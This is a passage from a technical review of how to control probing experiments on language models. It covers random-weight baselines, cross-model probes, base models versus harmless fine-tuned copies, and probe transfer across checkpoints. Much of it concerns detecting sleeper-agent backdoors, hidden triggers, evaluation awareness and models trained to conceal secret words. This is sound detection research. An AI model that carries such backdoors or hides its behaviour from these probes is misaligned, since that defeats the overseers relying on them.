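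p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The study applied this test to three tasks, using 100 random copies. In the first, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Averaging a random network's activations over a sentence probably preserves much of the information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. In the second task, predicting parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

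The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. The study kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. A study should specify whether it kept the trained embeddings, because keeping them tests what the trained layers add, while randomising everything tests what training as a whole adds.

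Random-weight scores are also above chance for recent models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw coordinates of three models for interpretable features, then repeated the search on one random-weight version of each. The trained and random versions scored 0.801 and 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The study attributes the signal remaining in the random versions to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers.

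A random-weight network is a different control from the random directions in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which replace the fitted probe but still use the trained model. The random-weight control fits a probe in the usual way, but to an untrained network. If the probe does better on the trained model, some of the training mattered, but it may have been the pretraining.

### A different model processing the same prompts

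Any capable model may represent how hard, vague or alarming a prompt is. To test whether a probe depends on anything specific to the model under study, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to another model's activations, still using the first model's labels.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values commonly trained into chat models, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 and gave some other response to 58. A probe at the last prompt token predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 at the best layer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had written none of the responses, predicted the large model's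 behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which is about 60% of the large model's improvement over chance.

Jalal-Kamali argues that ambiguous prompts cannot explain the remaining gap, but adds that the larger model processing the same prompt in more detail may explain part of it. This is a serious limitation when one model is 70 times the size of the other. A model of similar size from another developer would make a fairer comparison. With only 100 prompts, each figure also has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

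In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) would answer questions correctly. They fitted probes to each model's own activations and to those of the other two. On factual questions, two of the three models' own activations gave no clear advantage over another model's. On mathematics problems, no model's own activations gave a clear advantage.

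Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal about one model's success also helps to predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for all three models and all three factual datasets. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

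In the restricted test, part of the 5% gap may come from misleading signals in the other model's activations. Suppose Gemma's activations reveal which facts Gemma can recall. Over all questions, this helps to predict Llama's success because the models usually agree. Where they disagree, the same signal always gives the wrong prediction for Llama. A gap between two models therefore shows that at least one has a signal of its own, but not which one. Because the gap appeared for all three models, such a signal is unlikely to be confined to one of them.

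*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test without probes. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect answers. Each model learned to predict its own behaviour in one version of the test and the other model's behaviour in another. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the study found no evidence that a model has special access to its own state.

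A useful probe may not depend on anything specific to the model that acts. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used probes on a frozen Qwen3.5-9B to predict when an agent's long history of searches and tool results needs compressing and when the agent needs earlier information back. The probes' AUROCs were 0.831 and 0.765, compared with 0.751 and 0.552 for the history's length and number of turns.

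When Wang, Yao and colleagues deployed the compression probe, the same frozen Qwen model processed the history while other models carried out the tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the acting model, the system used 73% fewer tokens and the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4. This arrangement is practical because it works even when the acting model's activations are unavailable, but it provides no evidence that the acting model represents its own need for memory. The labels don't either, because they came from another language model's judgement of what was needed, not from what the agent did.

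### The base model and the labelling problem

The base model is the natural comparison for deciding whether fine-tuning created a signal, because it differs from the model under study only in the fine-tuning. An unrelated model would also differ in architecture, size and training data. However, the base model does not show the behaviour that the probe is meant to predict. For example, a sleeper agent's base model never defects, so it provides no positive cases of its own.

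Researchers run the fine-tuned model on every prompt, record whether it misbehaves, and use that result to label both models' activations for the prompt. The probe on the base model then measures how well the base model's activations separate the prompts on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves from the rest, and does not predict the base model's own behaviour.

A high probe score on the base model therefore isn't evidence that the base model was inclined to misbehave. For the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code, a probe can separate the same prompts in the base model as long as that model represents dates and topics.

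The shared labels make the comparison fair in one respect, because if the fine-tuned model misbehaves on only some runs of a prompt, the resulting noise limits both probes equally. When both models sometimes show the behaviour, as with refusals, each model could instead be labelled by its own behaviour, but this would lose that advantage. If the base model refuses 5% of prompts and the fine-tuned model refuses half, the two probes also have different targets and different numbers of positive examples, so their scores could differ even if both models represented harmful requests in the same way.

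For triggered behaviour, researchers can also test probes only on prompts that contain the trigger, predicting which of them lead to misbehaviour. A probe on the base model then can't rely on its easiest cue, the presence of the trigger. This test works only if the backdoor sometimes fails or depends on a second condition, such as the topic.

### What the null result on Claude 2 shows

Anthropic's defection probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it in the ordinary Claude 2 model. The experiment did not test whether the signal existed before the sleeper-agent training, because the probe's direction came from generic yes-or-no questions and nobody trained a probe on Claude 2 with labelled examples of the trigger.

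For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, the direction from the yes-or-no questions is (1, 0), and the coding prompts have the following mean activations.

| Model | Prompts with "2023" | Prompts with "2024" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trigger readable | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Base model, trigger not readable | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Sleeper agent | (2, 1) | (6, 4) |

In both versions of the base model, both kinds of prompt score 2 along (1, 0), so the fixed direction gives a null result. In the first version, a probe trained on labelled prompts could still separate them perfectly using the second coordinate. In that case, fine-tuning would have linked an existing signal for the year to the direction that separates "no" from "yes". In the second version, fine-tuning would have created the whole signal.

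The null result on Claude 2 is compatible with both possibilities. A trained probe would probably have detected the trigger, since the year appears explicitly in the prompt and even random-weight networks preserve the identity of words. The result does establish that the fixed direction does not respond to dates or coding questions in every model.

### A copy fine-tuned on harmless answers

A probe may score much higher on a misbehaving model than on its base model for reasons other than the misbehaviour, because any fine-tuning changes activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fine-tuned 20 models to conceal one of five secret words, then used a linear probe to classify each activation by the hidden word or as coming from the base model. The probe separated the base model from the fine-tuned ones perfectly at every layer and in every setting tested.

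The remedy is to train a harmless copy by fine-tuning the same base model on the same prompts, trigger included, for the same number of steps, but with normal answers. The difference between the probe's scores on the two copies estimates what training on the bad answers added. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses this design to measure behaviour. Its harmful and control datasets have the same prompts, subject area and format, and differ only in the responses. For each behaviour, the study subtracts the change in the control model from the change in the model trained on harmful responses.

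Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show what can go wrong without such a copy. They inserted backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and searched for them by comparing the backdoored models with the original. One method uses the weight changes to rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to it. In some of the backdoored models, the trigger ranked first or second.

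The trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so its high rank in the backdoored model was not evidence of a backdoor. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain an unusual string evidently teaches a model to respond to the string, even if the string doesn't affect the answer. The controls also ruled out a second apparent detection, in which words associated with refusal ranked high for one of the backdoors.

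In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found that even unrelated fine-tuning runs change a model in similar ways. Khilar took two models without backdoors, both fine-tuned from the same base, and ranked tokens by how strongly the weight changes affected them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Comparing a suspect model only with its base would therefore mostly reveal what fine-tuning does to that base in general.

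Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

standard score = (score in suspect model − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, whereas the uncorrected method found none of the triggers. The same calculation would work for a probe. An AUROC of 0.97 on a misbehaving copy is weak evidence if five harmless copies score between 0.93 and 0.98, but much stronger evidence if they all score between 0.86 and 0.89.

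A harmless copy that always answers normally can do so without distinguishing prompts that contain the trigger from those that don't. A misbehaving copy has to distinguish them, and learning any conditional response, harmful or not, might produce a strong signal. This can be tested with a second kind of harmless copy that responds to the trigger with a harmless change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of this kind, the Gaperon family, which continue English text in another language after a trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, individual features in the activations often separated prompts with the trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. If a signal is as strong in a model that switches languages as in one that writes vulnerable code, it reflects a learned condition rather than anything specific to harm.

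A trained model can also encode a property that was no use in training. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting models.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers fine-tune a chat model to give reckless financial advice to inexperienced investors and good advice to everyone else. Users reveal their inexperience in many ways, so no single word triggers the reckless advice. The researchers also fine-tune a harmless copy of the chat model on the same prompts, with good advice in every answer. They label each test prompt by whether the misbehaving model gives reckless advice. To predict these labels, they train one classifier on the prompt text alone and a separate probe on each model's activations.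 The figures are invented.

| Source of the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.70 |
| Activations of the base model | 0.82 |
| Activations of the harmless copy | 0.88 |
| Activations of the misbehaving copy | 0.97 |

The text-only classifier can partly predict the behaviour from wording alone. The user's inexperience is easier to detect from the base model's activations than from the text, and easier still after fine-tuning on financial questions, even when the answers are good. Only the increase from 0.88 to 0.97 is specific to training on reckless advice. A study that reported only the 0.97, or compared it only with 0.5, would attribute the probe's entire performance to the misbehaviour.

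Which step is largest depends on the scale. In AUROC, it is the 0.12 increase from the text to the base model, but AUROC cannot exceed 1, so increases near the top are harder to achieve. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The four AUROCs then correspond to distances of 0.74, 1.29, 1.66 and 2.66, so the last step is the largest on this scale.

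If the harmless copy also scored 0.97, fine-tuning on these prompts would explain the entire increase over the base model. If the base model scored 0.97, the probe's score would provide no evidence that fine-tuning had changed the signal. In either case, the probe would still predict reckless advice, so it could still be useful as a warning system.

### Fitting and testing on every model

Training a separate probe on each model shows whether a signal is readable in each, but not whether it lies in the same direction in both. The probes for the base model and the fine-tuned model might both score 0.95 while using entirely different directions. Researchers can check this by applying each probe, unchanged, to the other model's activations.

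Transferring a probe between a base model and its fine-tuned copies makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the activation coordinates usually keep much of their meaning. Unrelated models may not have the same number of coordinates. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used probes to identify which steps in a model's reasoning were important. On GPT-OSS's activations, a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself was 78.3% accurate, while probes trained on four other models were 54% to 62% accurate, even after the researchers aligned the activations.

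A base model and one fine-tuned model give four combinations. The table shows what they would look like, assuming for simplicity that activations within each class vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes of prompt. The AUROCs follow from the formula above, where s is the component of the shift along the probe's direction.

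| Effect of fine-tuning | Shift in base | Shift in fine-tuned | Base probe on base | Base probe on fine-tuned | Fine-tuned probe on base | Fine-tuned probe on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: already present | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Amplified | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Re-encoded | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Created | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
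| New signal beside the old | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

If the signal was already present before fine-tuning, every combination of probe and model scores about equally well. If fine-tuning amplified the signal, the direction stays the same but the classes move further apart, so even the base model's probe does better on the fine-tuned model than on the base model. If fine-tuning re-encoded the signal, each probe works only on the model it was trained on. If fine-tuning created the signal, the only combination that works is the fine-tuned model's probe on the fine-tuned model.

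The last of these combinations cannot separate the outcomes on its own, because it gives 0.98 or 0.99 in every row. Adding a probe trained on the base model separates "created" from "re-encoded", but separating "re-encoded" from "already present" also requires the transferred probes.

Saying that fine-tuning "created" the information means only that fine-tuning made it readable with a linear probe, since the base model's activations already contained it in some form.

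A transfer can fail for reasons other than re-encoding. The base model's probe may depend partly on a cue, such as prompt length, that fine-tuning has altered or removed. A difference-of-means direction may change because the mix of other properties in the two classes affects the two models differently. If the study measures accuracy at a fixed cut-off, a uniform shift of the activations can also look like a failed transfer. A researcher should report a transferred AUROC far below 0.5 as it is, instead of reversing it afterwards.

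The harmless copy adds a third row and column. In the financial example, the complete grid might look like this.

| Probe trained on | Tested on base | Tested on harmless copy | Tested on misbehaving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmless copy | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Misbehaving copy | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The base model's probe improves from 0.82 to 0.88 on both copies, so fine-tuning on financial questions amplified the existing signal whatever the answers were. The misbehaving copy's own probe scores 0.97 on that copy's activations, higher than either of the other two probes, so training on reckless advice also added a signal in a new direction. The misbehaving copy's probe still scores 0.72 on the base model because its direction combines the new signal with the old one.

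Some studies measure only part of such a grid. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained probes on an unmodified model to estimate whether it treated statements as true, then applied the same probes to fine-tuned versions to measure how far fine-tuning had altered those beliefs. With this design, a change in the score could come from a change in belief or in how the model encodes it. Training new probes on the fine-tuned versions would help distinguish the two.

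### Matching the comparisons

A comparison between models is fair only if everything except the model stays the same, including the tokens. Chat models use special markers at the end of the user's turn. A model that has only been pretrained may have seen few of these, so probing the last marker puts it at a disadvantage. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* avoided this by omitting the markers and probing the last token of each statement. The positive and negative prompts also need to match. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes that had to distinguish a real trigger from a false one made of only its last word, so they could not succeed by recognising that word alone.

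Each model needs its own, equally wide search for the best layer, using only training prompts. If researchers reuse the fine-tuned model's best layer for the base model, they may miss a signal that the base model represents at another depth. A transferred probe should use the layer chosen for the model on which it was trained.

The probes also need the same number of labelled prompts and the same choice of penalties. Zhang and Bowman found that the gap between two models can depend heavily on the amount of data, so it is best to report scores for several training-set sizes. If a probe needs 50 examples to find a signal in the fine-tuned model but 5,000 in the base model, the signal has become much more accessible, even if the final scores are equal.

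Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds produces different weights and possibly different probe scores. Comparing one misbehaving copy with one harmless copy therefore cannot show whether a difference in scores comes from the training data or from chance. Splitting the prompts in several ways does not solve this, because every split uses the same two copies.

The number of seeds limits how low a test's p-value can be. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared methods over five paired splits with a sign-flip test, which considers every way of reversing the signs of the five differences. At least two of the 2⁵ = 32 ways always give a result as extreme as the one observed, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. The same limit would apply to five pairs of fine-tuned copies. With six pairs, the lowest possible value is 0.031.

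The confidence interval should be for the difference between two models on the same prompts. Suppose one probe is right on 340 of 400 prompts and another on 320, a difference of 5 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, which includes zero. If both probes are right or wrong together on 372 prompts, and the first is right on 24 of the other 28 and the second on 4, the paired interval is about 2.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero. For AUROC, researchers can repeatedly resample the test prompts, score both probes on each sample and record the difference. If the prompts come from templates, researchers should resample whole templates. The resulting interval describes only the two trained probes tested, so variation between training seeds needs a separate interval.

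## What probes find before and after fine-tuning

Studies that compare real checkpoints cover only some combinations of the checkpoint a probe is fitted on and the one it is tested on. Most found a readable signal in the earlier model, which leaves the harder question of how much fine-tuning strengthened or moved it.

### Evaluation awareness at each stage of Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 developers released their models after each stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used four versions of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and the final reasoning model. For each version, the researchers computed a new difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. They then tested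 whether the direction separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

The directions from the pretrained models already separated the two kinds of prompt. AUROC rose after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The directions also changed after supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed again. The pretrained model's direction had a cosine similarity with the later ones of 0.72 in the smaller model (44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger (34 degrees). The three later directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (less than four degrees).

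This looks like amplification with some re-encoding, but the study did not test the pretrained model's direction on the later versions, which would distinguish the two. The rise in AUROC could also reflect growing sensitivity to format. The probe read the last token of the chat template, which the pretrained model has had less training on, and this alone could change the probe's direction.

The models' behaviour changed at the same stage. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response to a MASK question showed any sign that the model thought it was being tested. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of responses showing such signs rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. But the probe could not predict which prompts would produce these responses. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and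 in most models it was no higher than for random directions. A signal and a behaviour can therefore both increase during training without the signal predicting the behaviour on individual prompts.

### Reusing an old probe on a new model

Tsatsos ran the transfer test on the probes for unsafe requests. Each of the four pretrained models had two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1. Tsatsos applied the pretrained model's probe to each successor, keeping the same weights, layer and input scaling, and trained a new probe on each successor for comparison. The table gives the AUROCs on held-out groups of XSTest prompts, and the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the pretrained model and its successor.

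| Pretrained model | Successor | Old probe, old model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
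| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

The old probe's score fell by at most 0.011 on a successor model, and it rose in five of the eight cases. On OR-Bench, which Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The new probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old ones. The fine-tuned models were slightly easier to probe than the pretrained models, which roughly offset what the old probe lost because the direction had rotated. Comparing the old probe only with its original score would have missed both effects.

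The old cut-off transferred less well than the AUROC. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38–68% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, compared with 29–42% on the pretrained models. An operator who reuses a probe after fine-tuning should choose a new cut-off, even if the probe still ranks prompts as well as before.

Tsatsos gave every model the raw prompt without chat markers, which kept the tokens identical but differs from how people use chat models. Tsatsos also tried checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, but dropped them because their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the pretrained models. With so little change, a probe's success on these checkpoints would not show that it still works after a model changes more.

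Anthropic had seen a similar pattern with its defection probes. Tsatsos notes that the probes' directions generalised well between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not between those with different base models. Mahmoud and colleagues' two backdoored copies of Gemma 3 12B are a counterexample to generalisation within the same base model.

### How a probe survives when the direction turns

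A linear probe responds only to changes along its own weight vector, so the old probe can work almost as well as before even after a direction turns by 35 degrees.

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, and the mean for unsafe prompts differs from the mean for safe ones by (3, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives the two classes scores that are 3 apart on average. After fine-tuning, the difference between the means is (3, 2). The direction of the difference has turned by 34 degrees, but the average scores are still 3 apart because the probe gives the second coordinate zero weight. If the spread along the first coordinate is also unchanged, the old probe's AUROC stays the same.

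A new probe could do better by using both coordinates. If activations within each class vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1, the new probe separates the classes by √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 standard deviations. The old probe captures 3/3.6 = 83% of this, which is the cosine of 34 degrees. In general, under this assumption,

share of the successor's separation that the old probe keeps = cos θ

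where θ is the angle between the old and new directions. The angle therefore determines how the old probe compares with a new one, not how it compares with its own earlier score.

The loss of separation looks smaller when measured by AUROC. For the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of 2.09 standard deviations. At an angle of 35 degrees, the predicted separation is 82% of that, which would still give an AUROC of 0.886.

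On the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts. This can happen when activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the second coordinate in the example varied four times as much as the first, it would barely help a new probe, and the old one would keep 99% of the separation at the same angle. On the chat models, the old probes did better than predicted in some families and worse in others, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

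### Why angles need control directions

An angle of 35 degrees is hard to interpret by itself. It is small compared with the nearly 90 degrees between random directions, but someone expecting no change could take it as evidence that distillation had altered how the model represents harm.

Tsatsos therefore measured how far directions unrelated to safety had turned. There are 35 ways to divide the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four, and each gives an arbitrary label and a corresponding difference-of-means direction. Three more labels recorded whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. This made 38 control directions in total.

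Distillation turned the safety direction slightly more than any of the 35 arbitrary directions in three model families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. In every family, it turned the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction. Since distillation turned directions in general about as much as the safety direction, the size of the turn is no evidence that distillation specifically affected the representation of harm.

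The cosine also depends on how the coordinates are scaled, because transformers have a few coordinates with very large values that can dominate it. Without rescaling, the cosine for one distilled model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the pretrained model gave stable results.

The Olmo 3 comparison used unscaled activations and had no control directions to compare its cosines against, so the values of 0.72 and 0.83 do not show that supervised fine-tuning affected evaluation awareness in particular. The near-perfect agreement among the later stages is more informative because it shows that preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely changed the direction.

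### The text and the answer position

Where a probe reads the prompt affects how well it transfers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their final post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts.

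Laubrock trained a probe at every layer of one version of a model and tested it on the other version. Performance was measured by d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, which is the quantity s in the AUROC formula Φ(s/√2). For probes on activations from the text's own tokens, transfer lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average reduction was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A fall in d′ from 2.66 to 1.66 lowers the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.88.

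New probes trained on the post-trained models recovered some of this loss, but not always all of it. In four of the six families, on at least one kind of text, they did worse at the last token than new probes trained on the pretrained model. Post-training had therefore changed how the signal was encoded at that position and, in some models, made it harder for probes to read.

The stability at the text tokens is less certain than it looks. For newspaper articles and textbook summaries, the probes usually had the highest d′ the test could measure, so a moderate change would not have shown. For chat messages, d′ had more room to change, and it fell by at most 0.16 in any model. However, a word-count classifier separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes, so much of the stable information may have been about vocabulary.

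These results may help explain why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well. Those probes used activations averaged over the last eight tokens of a bare request, with no question or chat marker after it. Probes for later behaviour usually use activations from the end of the full prompt, where Laubrock found the greatest change.

### When a perfect probe misses the change

Laubrock also tested statements whose truth depends on the word "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." New probes at the last token separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But the d′ of the models' own answers rose after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 7B and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure, in Apertus 1.5 8B. The negative value means that the pretrained Apertus model tended to favour "True" more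 for false statements than for true ones.

The new probes indicated that the truth of negated statements was already present in the pretrained models. Probes trained only on statements without "not" indicated that fine-tuning changed how it related to the truth of ordinary statements. On the pretrained models, these probes scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Their directions seem to have represented whether the city and country belonged together, whatever the sentence claimed about them. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way had d′ values of +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus.

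Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one while it ran, to locate the change. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens after layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus, copying the activations at those tokens transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself. The probes at the last token could not have shown this because they already scored the maximum.

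### A signal that fine-tuning connected to an answer

Comparing released checkpoints cannot show which part of training caused a change. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, added about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. The labels for these judgments were correct in one version and random in another.

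| Added judgments | d′ of answers on newspaper articles | Loss when probes transfer at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |

The losses are for the upper third of the layers. Training on random labels taught the model nothing useful about authorship but still changed how it encoded the signal at the answer position. A probe can therefore fail to transfer there because of training on a question, even if the model has not learned to answer it. A harmless copy is meant to reveal this kind of effect. At the text tokens, probes transferred almost without loss in every version.

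The models trained on correct news labels judged the chat messages worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58. Features that mark news as AI-written apparently indicated the opposite in chat messages. Laubrock tested this explanation by fitting a probe on news texts in the pretrained model, before this fine-tuning, and using it to score the 300 chat messages. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the correctly trained models' later answers, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

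Text-only classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 for word counts and 0.43 for character sequences. The probe's correlation was still about 0.6 after controlling for either. When designing this test, Laubrock already knew that the models misjudged the chat messages, but did not use the models' answers to fit the probe.

This is the clearest case in which a probe on an earlier model predicted what a fine-tuned model would do. It is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning can connect an existing signal to a new behaviour, which the null result on Claude 2 did not rule out. However, the behaviour was a one-word judgment, and the training examples explicitly taught it.

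### A truth probe frozen before fine-tuning

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fitted its frozen truth probe on finished chat models, using 1,600 simple statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. When the researchers trained the probe on three of these subjects and tested it on the fourth, AUROC averaged 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B.

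They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about an invented company and its AI system. As an unwanted side effect, the models also began to treat unrelated invented things as real. The researchers measured this by comparing how likely a model was to answer "real" or "fictional" when completing sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". For made-up names, the probability of "real" rose from about 6% to 60% in Qwen and from about 21% to 71% in Llama.

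The frozen probe detected much less of this change. It scored statements about the existence of real, fictional and made-up things. In Qwen, its AUROC for separating the real things from the rest fell from 0.84 to 0.65. In Llama, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, despite the large change in the completions. Even in Qwen, the two measures showed different changes. The completions indicated that the made-up things had become more credible, but the probe's average probability for them rose only from 45% to 50%. Its average probability for real things fell more, from 76% to 60%.

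The researchers also tested the probe on ordinary factual statements of the kinds used to train it, to check whether the loss came from a change in how the model encodes truth. In Qwen, the probe's AUROC on these statements stayed at 0.968 or above in plain text, so fine-tuning had not completely changed the encoding. In chat format, it fell from 0.978 to 0.899, so changes in encoding probably caused some of the loss.

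Further training can also reverse the decline. The probe's AUROC for existence statements rose to 0.91, above its score on the original model, after supervised fine-tuning taught the Qwen models to conceal the behaviour described in the documents. A frozen probe's score is therefore not a simple measure of how much a model has changed.

The study's main proposal is grafting, which means learning the weight changes on the pretrained model and then adding them to the chat model. In Qwen, grafting caused about half as much damage, measured by the probe's AUROC, which was 0.75 instead of 0.65.

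### Searching for changes without labels

Every probe described so far needed someone to choose a property and supply examples of it. Another approach is to compare the activations of two models directly to find what changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and took the activations at the first five tokens, halfway through the layers. At each of these positions j, they calculated the average difference over all passages:

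δ̄_j = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Two methods translated these difference vectors into words. The first inserted the vector into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". The second added the vector to the model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data.

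The researchers tested 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts, giving bad medical advice or concealing a secret word. They gave GPT-5 the results from the activation differences and let it send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. GPT-5 identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts but no activation differences, it did so for 39%.

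The differences appear because all the fine-tuning examples share a topic, so a model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. Removing the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning made the traces too weak for GPT-5 to reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left little or no trace even without this mixing.

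This is another reason to expect unusually strong signals in sleeper agents, which also come from narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour, though in some of their models this also weakened the false beliefs they were trying to instil.

A constant difference cannot by itself help a probe separate prompts, because it shifts every score by the same amount, w·δ̄. But it can push harmless prompts over a fixed cut-off, which may be one reason Tsatsos saw more false alarms after moving probes to the distilled models.

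### Features that only seem new

Crosscoders search for changes in more detail. A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature j has a single strength f_j(x) for a given text x, but a separate direction in each model:

base activation ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j^base

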